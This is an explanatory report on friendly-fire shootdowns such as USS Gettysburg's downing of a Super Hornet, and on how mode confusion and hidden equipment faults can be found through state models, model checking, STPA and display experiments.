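At 11:23 the cruiser detected two tracks coming toward it. The first was a Super Hornet that had been refueling other jets. It had checked in with the carrier's approach controllers and was descending through 2,000 feet at 300 knots. The second jet was five nautical miles behind it, at 5,000 feet. The watch team mistook both for Houthi cruise missiles. Hodges and two of his officers had about a minute to decide. The ship fired an SM-2 missile at the first jet in what they believed was self-defense, and fired at the second about 40 seconds later.

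The first crew assumed the missile was meant for a drone until it turned toward them. Both men ejected just before it hit, and rescuers recovered them. The second pilot used his afterburners to speed away, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind him. Gettysburg also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

### What the faults looked like

Like Vincennes, Gettysburg used the Aegis combat system. It had several ways to recognize a friendly jet. Its IFF equipment could query aircraft in Mode 5, an encrypted military code. Each aircraft reported its own position and identity over Link 16, a radio data network. Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) combined radar data from several ships and aircraft into a shared air picture. According to Shukla, all three had known problems when the ship deployed.

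The table lists the main faults and the temporary reduction in radar coverage. The published passages mention the problems but don't describe the screens, so the last two columns are inferences from how each function works.

| Function | Problem | Likely appearance on a display | Easily mistaken for |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFF replies | Data on screen were stale | A reply that no longer matches the aircraft's position | A current reply, or one from another aircraft |
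| Mode 5 | Encrypted replies did not appear | A track with no friendly reply | An aircraft that did not answer |
| IFF and CEC | The system did not match replies to shared tracks | A track still marked "unknown" | An aircraft nobody has identified |
| Link 16 | Connection dropped, or position reports went missing | No friendly symbol from the jet's own reports | An aircraft outside the network |
| Radar | Crew reduced coverage so a helicopter could land | A track that vanishes and later returns as a new one | A missile that has just appeared |

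In most of these cases, operators can mistake a fault on the ship for information about the aircraft. The Army's old Stinger handled this better, because it made one sound when the IFF set was broken and another when an aircraft failed to answer. Gettysburg's operators apparently had no signal that separated the two as clearly.

Link 16 was down on the ship from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m., more than two hours before the shootdown. How well it worked afterward is less clear. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who had commanded three Aegis cruisers, wrote an early account of the incident, Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. He repeats a report that the jet was not transmitting on Link 16, but also says that Gettysburg's software sometimes held up position reports from aircraft. If so, a jet transmitting normally could have seemed silent. The Navy's investigation also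 refers to a problem with these position reports.

Aegis cruisers routinely shut down a large part of their main radar when a helicopter takes off or lands, because the beam could harm the helicopter. Gettysburg's coverage was reduced for this reason until shortly before it fired. The Hawkeye overhead, which might have filled the gap, was having trouble with its own radar.

According to Eyer, at least one operator had received a valid Mode 5 reply from the Super Hornet before the coverage was reduced. When the radar found the jet again, someone labeled it an incoming missile. Eyer wrote months before the Navy released its report and relied on unnamed sources, so this part is uncertain. It would explain how a correctly identified jet became unknown within minutes, since its identity was attached to a track that had disappeared.

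### A fault that some people knew about

Some people aboard knew about the IFF trouble. In the week before the shootdown, the watch officer's logbook recorded an average of 11 Mode 5 failures a day. In the last five hours before it, operators recorded five IFF failures and reset the equipment each time, but nobody reported them up the chain of command. The strike group's standing orders required every American unit to have fully working IFF, but its staff did not know that Gettysburg's was failing.

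According to The Washington Times (2025), while the jets were returning, a new watch team took over in the combat information center, the room from which the crew directs combat. The new operators did not know about the IFF malfunction, and the Super Hornets appeared on their screens as unknown contacts.

Investigators blamed distractions and the "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. The published passages do not explain why the earlier watch did not mention the faults. Perhaps operators who could clear a fault with a reset, several times a shift, stopped thinking it was worth reporting. Frequent alerts had made the McCain's captain distrust the automation, but frequent failures on Gettysburg do not seem to have made the people deciding whether to fire any more cautious.

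They did have other evidence. The investigation cites "multiple data points" that should have shown the jets were friendly. The first jet's speed may have been one of them, since 300 knots is about half the speed of the Exocets that hit Stark, although cruise missiles vary in speed. The carrier also knew the jet was about to land, so a question over the radio could have settled the matter.

Several people on the carrier could have spoken up too. Eyer writes that one of them said on the air defense circuit that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully enough for anyone to act on it. At 11:25 a military lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed friendly tracks where the display had shown a missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, who was supervising the fight for the admiral, gave no order to stop for almost five minutes.

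The group operated by "command by negation", so Gettysburg could fire unless a superior overruled it. A weapon's automatic mode works in much the same way, with a computer in place of the ship. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) reports that investigators thought the admiral should have stopped the second shot. He had only about 40 seconds after the first shot to do so. The five-minute silence is harder to excuse. Both missiles had finished their flights well before the silence ended, but other friendly aircraft were still in the air, and Gettysburg could have fired again.

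### The captain and the software

The investigation concluded that Hodges's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available to him. It found that he had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. But it also found that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had constrained him, and that people at several levels could have prevented the shootdown.

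The causes given in the public summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) are too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that subordinates did not challenge a mistaken decision firmly enough. The summary does not mention equipment.

But at a briefing the same day, a Navy official told reporters that the IFF problem "was not just a cruiser issue" and had turned up "across the board". Another official said the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown correcting faults in Aegis. The Navy also began 15 training initiatives.

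The finding against Hodges is compatible with the wider IFF fault. More than 30 American warships had fought in the region, and if many of them had the same fault, the fault alone was not enough to make a crew shoot down a friendly jet. Gettysburg's crew also had a newly arrived watch team, mistakenly believed that everyone had landed, and had little experience working with this carrier's aircraft.

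Seven days out of 45 is about 15%. Shukla quotes the report's figure for a longer period, the first three months of the deployment, when Gettysburg was with the group on 23% of flying days. A cruiser's crew that regularly watches the same jets return learns what a tanker on approach looks like and when to expect it, and that familiarity matters most when the identification equipment fails.

Eyer puts more of the blame on the Navy's engineers. He writes that they delivered the ship's software without telling the crew about three faults, which held up position reports, Mode 5 replies and electronic warfare messages. The electronic warfare fault had been known since 2021. In his account, an operator recognized the jet from its radar emissions and pressed a button to report it, but the message got stuck in the system. If the operator had also reported it aloud, someone might have stopped the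 launch.

The Navy has since confirmed a widespread IFF problem, which supports part of this account. It has not said publicly that it kept the faults from the crew. Even if the Navy did withhold them, that would explain why the operators did not understand the cause, but it would be a weaker explanation for why they failed to report symptoms they had been logging every day.

More senior people also had warnings. Business Insider reports that early in the deployment the Navy found "significant degradation" in the ship's core interoperability system, which affected identification, tracking and the coordination of weapons. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the group's total risk properly.

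Hodges left the ship in January 2025 after a standard two-year tour, according to The Washington Times. The Navy has not published what penalties he or anyone else received. He had the authority to wait and, in the investigators' view, enough information to justify waiting. Even if he is held responsible, the hidden faults explain much of why firing looked right to him.

### Does hidden degradation count as mode confusion?

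The Gettysburg incident can reasonably be considered a case of mode confusion. A mode can be a state as well as a setting, and the state of the ship's IFF changed what the display meant. A missing Mode 5 reply was a reason to suspect the aircraft only while the IFF equipment was working. The failure also resembled an indirect mode change, because no one had commanded it.

The faults may also have changed what the crew's commands did. Eyer writes that Aegis automatically sends an IFF query before any missile shot and will not fire at a target that returns a valid Mode 5 reply. If so, Aegis would block an order to fire on a friendly jet when IFF was working, but carry it out when IFF was not. A crew unaware of the failure would not know it had lost this safeguard.

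The case also does fairly well on the test of what a warning would have changed. If someone had told Hodges at 11:23 that the ship was not reliably receiving Mode 5 replies, he might well have called the carrier before firing. But he would still have thought that the Houthis were attacking and that all the friendly jets had landed. A warning that two jets were about to land would have been more useful, though it would not have been about modes.

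The argument against calling this mode confusion is that nobody on Gettysburg selected a mode or mistook one for another. The equipment was broken, and the crew did not know. If that counts as mode confusion, so does the case of the Tornado crew in 2003, whose IFF had failed without their knowledge. The term would soon cover almost any accident with an unnoticed fault, which is the kind of stretching that Dekker and Hollnagel complained about.

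The remedies also differ. A display of the crew's chosen settings would have helped Kao on the Chin Chiang, but on Gettysburg the same display could have shown IFF switched on while the replies were missing. The watch needed to know whether the equipment was working, which requires someone to test its output and pass on the result.

It is therefore clearer to treat hidden degradation as a separate cause that can lead to the same kind of error. The crew misjudged what its system could do and did not make a check that it would otherwise have made. Investigators also criticized sailors and officers for relying too much on the ship's technology, so overtrust is part of the explanation too.

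The reduced radar coverage is a better candidate for mode confusion in the ordinary sense. The crew selected it, it was temporary, and it changed what the radar could detect. An operator who forgot about it could easily mistake a jet that had been there all along for a missile that had just appeared. This is only a possibility, because there is no public evidence of what the operators thought about the coverage. There is no sign of confusion about the engagement mode, since Hodges deliberately decided to fire.

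### Three F-15s over Kuwait

Friendly fire again brought down American fighters in 2026. Slayton (2026) reports in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* that three F-15s were lost this way in the early weeks of the war with Iran. U.S. Central Command said at the time that Kuwaiti air defenses had shot them down by mistake during an Iranian attack and that all six crew members had survived.

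"Air defenses" can mean a missile battery on the ground or a fighter on patrol, so that statement does not identify the weapon. Kuwait owns Patriot batteries, the system involved in the 2003 shootdowns, but Central Command did not attribute the losses to Patriot or mention an operating mode or automation. During an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, a tired or hurried crew would have many chances to misidentify a jet, even without any confusion about settings.

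### The F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz

On December 4, 2026, a U.S. Air Force F-16 went down near the coast of Oman. Two days later, Central Command said its preliminary assessment was that the pilot had ejected because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". The pilot was rescued and is in good condition. In the same statement, quoted by China's state news agency, Xinhua (2026), Central Command said Iran's Revolutionary Guard had launched drones and missiles at merchant ships and American forces in the area beforehand.

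Central Command has not said what type of aircraft was responsible, whether it had a pilot on board, or what weapon it used. Aviation Week's *Friendly Fire Caused U.S. Air Force F-16 Crash Near Iran* (2026) describes the F-16 as shot down, which goes further than Central Command's statement. Slayton notes that it is unclear whether anything hit the jet. A pilot might also eject after losing control while trying to avoid a missile.

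On the same day, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell announced that the department would replace "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting" in its official terminology, because there is nothing friendly about it. The new term is less precise because it could also describe the case of the third aircraft, which Gettysburg targeted but never fired at.

Central Command's statement gives no evidence that artificial intelligence, an automatic firing mode or a pilot who misread a setting caused the loss, but it does not rule out any of them. To judge these explanations, investigators would need to establish how the other aircraft's weapons were set, what its displays showed and whether a person approved the shot. Central Command says a full investigation is under way. The Navy took almost a year to publish its report on Gettysburg and redacted much of it.

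## Checking a design for mode confusion

Analysts can find some potential mode confusion before anyone uses a system by comparing what the machine can do with what its operators can see and probably believe. They can check a simple system with pencil and paper and use computers for larger ones.

### Drawing the machine's states

Asaf Degani, a human factors researcher, draws a machine as a set of states joined by arrows. Each state is one combination of settings, which *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* calls a vector of all the active modes. Each arrow is a command or event that moves the machine from one state to another. The analyst then notes what the user can see in each state.

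In *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, Andre and Degani (1997) apply this method to the exit-ramp problem with a car's cruise control. Degani had experienced the problem himself after he overrode the cruise control with the accelerator for about ten miles and forgot that it was engaged.

Two of the five states in their model explain the surprise. In one, the cruise control is on but has never engaged, and in the other, it is engaged but the driver is overriding it with the accelerator. The switches look the same in both states, and Degani's car had no light to show that the system was engaged. When the driver lifts off the pedal, the car keeps slowing in the first state but holds the set speed in the second. Even a driver who understood the system perfectly could not tell from the controls which would happen.

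That driver would have to remember pressing a button ten miles earlier, and Andre and Degani do not accept memory as a substitute for a display. Their standard is strict for a car, since most drivers remember most of the time, but it suits weapons well because crews change shifts and take over equipment that someone else has set.

### The Degani and Heymann test

Degani and Michael Heymann, a computer scientist, developed this idea into a general test. A design fails if two states look the same to the user but respond to the same command in ways the user must tell apart.

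In symbols, let D(s) be what the user sees in state s. Let R(s, c) be the machine's response to command c in that state, described only in as much detail as the user's task requires. The design passes if, for every command and every pair of states:

D(s₁) = D(s₂) implies R(s₁, c) = R(s₂, c)

Without the words "must tell apart", every design would fail the test. A missile battery might fire from its first launcher in one state and its fourth in another. The crew may not need to know which launcher will fire, but it does need to know whether a command will fire a missile at all. Analysts also apply the test to events that nobody commands, such as the arrival of a new track.

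### A Patriot-like example with eight states

The following teaching model leaves out almost everything about a real Patriot battery. It keeps three features that mattered in the F/A-18 shootdown of 2003:

- The engagement mode is semi-automatic or automatic.
- The launchers are in standby or ready.
- A hostile track is absent or present. "Hostile" means only that the track meets the system's criteria, so it may be false.

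Three features with two options each give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states. Suppose the display shows the launchers and the track but hides the engagement mode. This is an assumption for the example, not a description of Patriot's screens. The operator then sees only four different views, each of which fits two states. The table shows what happens in each state when someone gives the order "bring launchers to ready".

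| Launchers | Hostile track | If the hidden mode is semi-automatic | If the hidden mode is automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standby | Absent | Launchers become ready | Launchers become ready |
| Standby | Present | Launchers become ready and wait for approval | Launchers become ready and fire |
| Ready | Absent | No change | No change |
| Ready | Present | No change; system is waiting for approval | No change; a launch is already under way |

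The design fails when the launchers are in standby and a hostile track is present. The operator sees the same screen and gives the same order in two states, but the system waits in one and fires in the other. Because the screens are identical, studying them more carefully would not help the operator tell the states apart.

The order to ready the launchers does no immediate harm when there is no track, but the hidden mode still matters. If a hostile track then appears, the system waits in semi-automatic mode and fires in automatic. An analyst therefore has to follow sequences of commands and events. Checking one command at a time would reveal no problem when the display shows launchers in standby and no track, even though in automatic mode the order lets the next hostile track trigger a launch.

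Adding the engagement mode to the display increases the number of views from four to eight, one for each state. No two states look alike any more, so the design passes for every command and event.

Instead of showing the mode, a designer could change the machine so that a "ready" order never fires at a track already on the screen. The order would then pass the test even with the mode hidden. But the design would still fail when a new track appeared while the launchers were ready.

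Even when a design passes the test, an operator can see "automatic" on the screen and forget what it implies. Hawley thinks this may have happened to the tactical director in 2003. The test doesn't detect this error because it assumes the user knows exactly how the machine behaves in every state.

To catch this problem, the analyst has to write down what the user believes and compare it with what the machine does. Suppose an officer believes that making launchers ready never causes a launch. This is true in seven of the eight states, so the officer could practice for years without learning otherwise. In the eighth state, the system is in automatic mode with the launchers in standby and a hostile track, and making the launchers ready causes a launch.

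A complete list of Patriot's states includes automatic fire with the launchers in standby, whether or not anybody plans to use that combination, as long as the analyst thought to include launcher status. Commanders began using standby to hold back automatic fire only during the war, so a designer who checked only the normal procedures could easily have missed the danger.

### Letting a computer search for surprises

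In larger systems a computer can make the same comparison. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, describes the machine and the user's beliefs about it as two state models. A program runs both models through every possible sequence of inputs and reports any sequence after which they disagree. This is a form of model checking, which engineers already used to find errors in computer hardware and communication protocols.

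Rushby tried this kind of check on an incident from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew simulators. A captain had set the autopilot to climb to 5,000 feet and stop there. As the aircraft got close, the autopilot switched by itself to a mode that levels off smoothly, which disarmed the instruction to stop. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb. That took the autopilot out of the leveling mode, and nothing was left to stop the climb. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," he said as the aircraft flew through its assigned altitude. It leveled off at about 5,500 feet.

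The imaginary pilot in Rushby's model believes that an altitude limit stays armed until the aircraft reaches it or the pilot cancels it. The program found the captain's sequence in 0.24 seconds.

Rushby then checked a repair that two other researchers had proposed after examining the autopilot's logic by hand. The program found that the repair created a new surprise, in which pressing the altitude hold button canceled the limit. When Rushby corrected that, the program found that the aircraft might still level off after the pilot pressed the arming button a second time to cancel the limit. After one more change, the machine's behavior matched the pilot's belief in all seven states the program could reach. Designers can easily create a new mode problem when they fix one by hand, but the check takes a fraction of a second, so they can test every revision.

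Rushby also modeled a forgetful pilot by adding a rule that could reverse the pilot's belief about the altitude limit at any moment. The program found many errors, but they no longer affected the pilot's actions once Rushby added a light showing whether the limit was armed and had the pilot check it before every action. The model doesn't cover a pilot who forgets what a state means, only one who forgets which state the system is in.

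These results apply to Rushby's model, and he did not know whether it matched the real autopilot. The aim was to find possible surprises, not to prove that there were none.

### Leveson's six warning signs

Analysts can also look for features that have confused people before. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, and her colleagues identified six. Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues list them in *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design* and apply them to an aircraft's descent software. The examples in the table come from the military cases, not from Leveson.

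| Feature | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous interface | An input or display has different meanings in different modes | A Predator B lever controlled fuel on one console and a camera on the other |
| Inconsistent behavior | Similar tasks need different actions | On the McCain, a transfer of control needed action at both stations in one steering mode and at only one in another |
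| Indirect mode change | The system changes mode without a command to do so | The McCain's throttles became unlinked when control of one shaft moved |
| Poor feedback | Operators cannot see the state or a coming change | Aegis gave an airliner a new track number without an alert |
| Limit on operator authority | The system refuses or restricts a command | Aegis rejected more than 20 requests for a guidance radar |
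| Unintended side effect | A command does something extra | An order to make Patriot launchers ready also fired them |

Rodriguez and colleagues found an indirect mode change with poor feedback in the descent software. If the aircraft went too fast near an altitude with a speed limit, the automation stopped the descent. The pilot saw a message about the speed, but the mode display did not change.

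The software was also inconsistent. When the aircraft was five knots too fast, it displayed a message to add drag, and the pilot had to use the speed brakes. When the aircraft was five knots too slow, it displayed a similar message to reduce drag, but the pilot did not have to do anything, because the automation would add power if the speed fell further. A pilot who learned from the second message that the automation would correct the speed would be wrong to expect the same after the first. Rodriguez and colleagues based the software loosely on that of the MD-11 airliner and made up many of the details, so these are not findings about a real aircraft.

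The list is best used to decide which parts of a design to examine. Some indirect mode changes are unavoidable, because an autopilot that never changed mode by itself would leave the pilot with most of the work. Leveson's group also found that it could not identify mode confusion from the software alone and had to add a simple model of how the user expected the software to behave.

### Turning the list into automatic checks

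In *Mode Confusion Analysis of a Flight Guidance System Using Formal Methods*, Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl (2003) turned several of Leveson's features into statements that a computer could try to prove. One concerned a mode called Roll, which pilots never select directly. They started with 19 known ways of entering Roll and tried to prove there were no others. The proof failed and exposed two more. People who knew the specification well had missed both, though neither was surprising in hindsight.

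They also proved that any two states with different modes would look different to the pilot. The eight-state example gains this property when the display shows the engagement mode. However, the same study found that the effect of one button depended partly on whether the copilot's flight director was on, which the pilot could find out only by looking at the copilot's screen. The proof had not covered this because the researchers had not counted the copilot's setting among the pilot's modes. They thought the problem was probably minor, but in a weapon system, a setting at someone else's console could matter much more.

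In *Evaluating a Specification for its Support of Mode Awareness*, Byrnes and Sturton checked the international standard for adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. One of their four rules is very close to the Degani and Heymann test. It requires two copies of the car in the same mode, with the same visible information, driver input and surroundings, to go to the same next mode.

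The program found 116 violations of the four rules. Byrnes and Sturton then modeled eight traffic scenarios to see whether a driver who misjudged the mode, and corrected the mistake late, could have a crash that an unconfused driver would avoid. This was possible for 62 of the violations, or 53%. The totals depend on some of the researchers' choices. For example, they assumed that speed was the only internal variable the driver could see, and they allowed every possible reading of the standard where it was vague. The driving scenarios are still useful because they help a designer decide which of the 116 possible problems to fix first.

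Some design flaws can cause mode confusion however good the display is. The slides *Modeling And Specifying Requirements for Safety Critical Systems* (2013) report a check of 4,319 logical expressions that defined mode changes. In 57 cases, the same input could lead to more than one mode, so even an operator who could see everything could not predict the result. The slides also include a military example, a weapons control panel that crews use to monitor weapons and prepare them for launch. The contractor's requirements for it had more than 250 variables.

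### Inadvertent launch in missile defense

The U.S. Missile Defense Agency used a broader method to assess its ballistic missile defense system, which joins radars, command centers and interceptors developed by separate programs. Each program had its own safety work, but combining the parts created new risks. The agency's method was based on STPA, a hazard analysis that Leveson developed. Analysts using STPA draw the system as control loops, in which commands go down and feedback comes up. The loops include operators and their commanders as well as software and equipment.

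Pereira, Lee and Howard (2006), in *A System-Theoretic Hazard Analysis Methodology for a Non-advocate Safety Assessment*, explain the steps. Analysts take every command in the system and consider four ways it could cause harm:

- Nobody gives it when the situation requires it.
- Someone gives it when it is wrong or unsafe.
- It comes too early, too late or out of order.
- It stops too soon.

They then search the design documents to find out whether each failure is possible and what would prevent it.

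The published example is a fictional interceptor system, so the paper does not reveal what the agency found in the real one. Pereira and colleagues examine a "fire enable" command, which allows a launch station to accept launch instructions. The command does not launch a missile by itself, but it removes a barrier to launch. The paper describes two ways the station could receive the command by mistake.

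In the first, the fire control computer is supposed to send "fire enable" only if an operator has entered a "weapons free" command and at least one track is active. Operators choose the rules that make old tracks inactive, such as a certain time without radar contact. If an operator turns off all these rules, old tracks stay active forever. An accidental "weapons free" command would then enable firing immediately, even with no threat in the sky. As with Patriot's "ready" order, an earlier setting changes what a later command does.

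The second path involves tests with a simulated interceptor. The launch station reports whether it is connected only to simulators or to any live interceptors, and the computer warns the operator if this changes. But the report takes a moment to arrive, and in that gap the computer could send a test command to a live launch station. This resembles the Chin Chiang accident, in which a practice command reached a real missile. A state model without timing would not include this path, because the status display is correct both before and after the gap.

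No part fails in either case, so analysts who look only for failed parts would miss both. This is a strong reason to study commands and settings too.

The analysts also know they are finished when they have considered every command, but the result depends on their judgment. In the example, they had to interview the developers because the documents did not make clear what counted as an active track. Analysts can also apply the method to past accidents, as McCarthy did with friendly fire by ground-based missiles. Bishop, Harrington and colleagues have since adapted STPA specifically to mode confusion in *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion* (2023).

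### Too many states and uncertain beliefs

Each additional two-way setting doubles the number of states. If each of the weapons control panel's 250 variables had only two values, there would be about 10⁷⁵ combinations. Model checkers routinely handle tens of millions of states, and sometimes far more, but analysts of large systems still have to simplify their models.

In *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu describe such proofs as applying to an "appropriately scaled model" of a system. The eight-state example treats all the launchers as one, which would hide any problem that arises when only some are ready.

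Equipment faults also add states. An analyst could have included "IFF failed" as a state in a model of USS Gettysburg's combat system. If a track without a friendly reply looked the same whether the IFF was working or broken, the design would fail the Degani and Heymann test. The method can therefore reveal faults that the display doesn't show, but only those the analyst has thought of.

The user's beliefs are harder to model because nobody can read them directly. Rushby suggests taking them from training materials and expert advice. Finding that a plausible belief leads to a surprise is useful even if many operators know better, but if it leads to none, operators with different beliefs may still be surprised. Training materials would have been a poor guide to what Patriot crews believed in April 2003, because the crews were working under an arrangement less than two weeks old.

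In *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025) try to reduce the guesswork, starting with a computer simulation of how a driver perceives, decides and acts. A program learns a small state model of the driver from the simulation's behavior. Another program then looks for a way to keep the car safe whatever the modeled driver does. The researchers acknowledge that the small model cannot match the simulation exactly, and they have not yet tried their procedure for correcting it. Some guesswork also remains because the simulation is itself a theory of how people behave.

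Other work still gives people a small role. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026) turns a hazard analysis of a robot that helps people dress into precise requirements. It notes that earlier requirement patterns for mobile robots did not explicitly include the human teammate.

A design is harder to check for mode confusion when a team operates it. With one operator, the analyst compares the machine's state with one person's belief about it. With two, the Patriot example has 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 combinations of actual state and beliefs, and a third operator makes 4,096. A computer can easily handle these numbers, but the analyst also has to model what each person hears from the others and expects them to do. The McCain's crew went wrong in what they heard from and expected of one another. Rushby proposed extending the method to several operators but did not do so in that study.

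### Systems with no short list of modes

All of these checks work best when designers can say what the machine will do in each state. *IDDMBSE* (2026), which proposes a design process for autonomous systems, warns that the simplified models needed for model checking quickly lose fidelity and that testing cannot rule out faults. It recommends combining model checking and testing with monitoring while the system runs.

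AI agents are harder to check because they choose their own steps toward a goal. In June 2026 the U.S. Department of War launched Agent Network, which will use agents to search intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices and identifies eight assumptions behind them that hold less well for such agents. One is that testers can define the range of possible behavior well enough to test a representative sample of it.

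An agent can select new sources and tools while it works, and its memory of earlier tasks can change what it does next. That memory is therefore part of its state, but no display could show all of it in a form an operator could use. Richard and colleagues think testers can still support narrower claims, such as that a system stays within a limited mission or obeys certain constraints while it runs. They also warn that these systems erode the operator's understanding of what the machine is doing, but leave how to test for that to later research.

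Their conclusions do not cover rule-based systems or older forms of machine learning. Even with an AI agent, designers could keep the engagement mode as an ordinary two-position switch outside the agent's control. An analyst could then check that nothing fires in semi-automatic mode without an operator's approval, but could not list every action the agent might recommend for approval.

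## Displays, training and rules that support mode awareness

In 1993 Sarter and Woods proposed several remedies for mode confusion: fewer and simpler modes, displays that explain what the automation is doing, training for unusual situations, and controls that block dangerous commands. They offered these as directions for research and wrote that researchers had "barely begun to study" the subject. Experiments support some displays and touch signals, but few tested weapon crews. The Navy's best test with experienced officers measured what they knew about nearby aircraft, not about modes.

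### Fewer modes and fuller displays

The simplest way to reduce mode confusion is to have fewer modes. According to Sarter and Woods, designers keep adding modes because customers want different things and because the most efficient method varies with the situation. But Patriot needs both of its engagement modes, because removing either would lead to more deaths in some wars.

Removing modes can also make the remaining ones ambiguous. On the Chin Chiang, crews used combat mode both to fire real missiles and to test circuits. A separate test mode that could not launch anything would have added a mode to the console but given "combat" only one meaning.

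If the modes have to stay, the display can make them clearer. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) recommends that a display show the current mode, the system's goals and behavior in that mode, and what will make the mode change. The mode should always be visible, and users should get clear notice of any change.

By that standard, a Patriot screen that shows the word "automatic" would also have to convey that the system will fire on a qualifying track as soon as a launcher is ready. This might have helped the tactical director in the F/A-18 case, whether the director did not know the mode or had forgotten what it implied. But the rule is design advice and does not include an estimate of how many errors such a display would prevent.

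Sarter and Woods also suggested displays that trace what the automation has done and predict what it will do next, but they noted that prediction is difficult because it depends on events that have not happened yet. An autopilot usually has a planned route to draw, whereas a missile battery's next action depends on a track that may never appear, so its display could only give a conditional forecast, such as "next hostile track: will fire".

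### Sounds and vibrations

Operators' eyes are often busy, so Sarter and Woods proposed announcing mode changes by sound or touch. They cited two experiments with ordinary computers: Monk (1986) used keyboard sounds that differed by mode, and Sellen, Kurtenbach and Buxton (1992) used a foot pedal in a text editor. People who held the pedal down to stay in a mode made fewer mode errors than people who had only a visual signal, partly because having to keep holding it makes the mode hard to forget.

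Sklar and Sarter (1999), in *Good Vibrations*, tested touch signals on pilots in a simulator. A vibration on the wrist signaled indirect mode changes, meaning changes the pilots had not commanded. The pilots noticed more of these changes, and did so faster, than with the usual visual display, and they did no worse on their other visual tasks. This is direct evidence that touch signals can help pilots notice such changes, but a vibration indicates only that something has changed, and the operator still has to know what the new mode does.

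Newer work on touch signals doesn't always measure mode awareness. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), each participant monitored ground vehicles and drones in 18 trials, using a screen, a vibrating vest or both. The study scores awareness as "demand", "supply" and "understanding", the parts of a self-rating questionnaire. A good score would not show that a participant knew which mode a vehicle was in. Sarter and Woods also distrusted such ratings, because people who have misjudged a situation often do not realize it until they see a replay.

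Alarms can also disrupt other tasks. In a dissertation on alerts for conflicts between aircraft, Colcombe found that people's tracking and memory were less accurate when the aids gave more false alarms. Sounds drew attention to the alert quickly, but at the expense of the other task. Adding an intermediate warning level to show how likely a conflict was did not eliminate the harm from frequent false alarms.

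Too many alerts can also cause crews to miss a real warning. Kahn and colleagues describe Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice disrupted its speed readings and the autopilot shut off. A stall warning sounded, but so many other alerts were active that the crew did not recognize the stall. On the USS Stark, the operator had silenced the missile alarm because it went off too easily.

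How disruptive an audible alert is depends largely on how often it sounds. An airliner may change modes many times during a busy approach, so a loud tone for each change would soon become a nuisance. A missile battery should rarely change its engagement mode, so a distinctive tone for that change would rarely interrupt the crew. A tone for every IFF fault on Gettysburg would have sounded about 11 times a day, and the crew might have learned to ignore it.

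### The Navy's decision aid

After Vincennes shot down Flight 655, the U.S. Navy started the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) research program. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes a prototype display for a ship's captain and tactical action officer.

Tests with existing displays had reproduced several of the problems reported from Vincennes in 1988. Experienced officers mixed up similar track numbers, such as 7003 and 7033. They confused climbing aircraft with descending ones, connected past events with the wrong track, and kept their first assessment of a threat despite new information. These results make it less likely that the mistakes on Vincennes were peculiar to its crew.

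The prototype used data the ship already had and left the decisions to the officers. One panel drew an aircraft's altitude and range over time, so nobody had to remember earlier readings. Another listed the evidence for and against the current assessment of a track, along with the assumptions behind it. A refined version added an arrow showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, much as Admiral Crowe had proposed.

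Eight teams of expert Navy officers tried an early version in a simulator. Each team worked through four crowded peacekeeping scenarios, two with the prototype beside its normal displays and two without it, for 32 runs in all. The researchers varied the order so that practice would not favor either condition.

With the prototype, teams identified significantly more of the important contacts early and midway through a scenario, but not clearly more late in it, perhaps because the threats had become obvious. They were also significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats. The prototype did not change how often teams warned aircraft or aimed a guidance radar at them.

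The officers also talked less, mainly because they no longer had to ask each other for basic data. Less talk frees the voice circuit and leaves fewer chances to mishear a number. It could also remove a check, since a colleague may catch a wrong setting when someone says it aloud. The prototype did not seem to stop people from questioning orders. Teams using it asked for clarification of ambiguous orders, such as those with a wrong track number, slightly more often, though the difference could be due to chance.

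This is unusually good evidence for a military display, because the participants were experienced and the researchers compared each team's performance with and without the new display. But the teams knew when they had the new display, and the researchers could not tell which panels had helped. The published results also do not include how often teams fired on friendly or neutral aircraft, the kind of mistake that had led to the program.

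The experiment did not test mode awareness either. The altitude panel would have been useful on Vincennes, but it would not have shown the Patriot director that "ready" meant "fire". The same experimental design would work well for testing a fuller mode display, with crews working half their scenarios with it and half without.

### When the automation is wrong

*Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007) reports a laboratory experiment in which 18 people made targeting decisions with a computer's help. Some versions of the aid only organized information, while others recommended a decision. Both kinds saved time when they were right.

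When a usually reliable aid made a mistake, people's accuracy fell more if the aid had recommended a decision than if it had only organized the information. When the aid was often wrong, both versions did harm. The first result is a reason to prefer displays like the Navy's prototype, which show the evidence and leave the choice to the crew, at least when the crew has time to read them.

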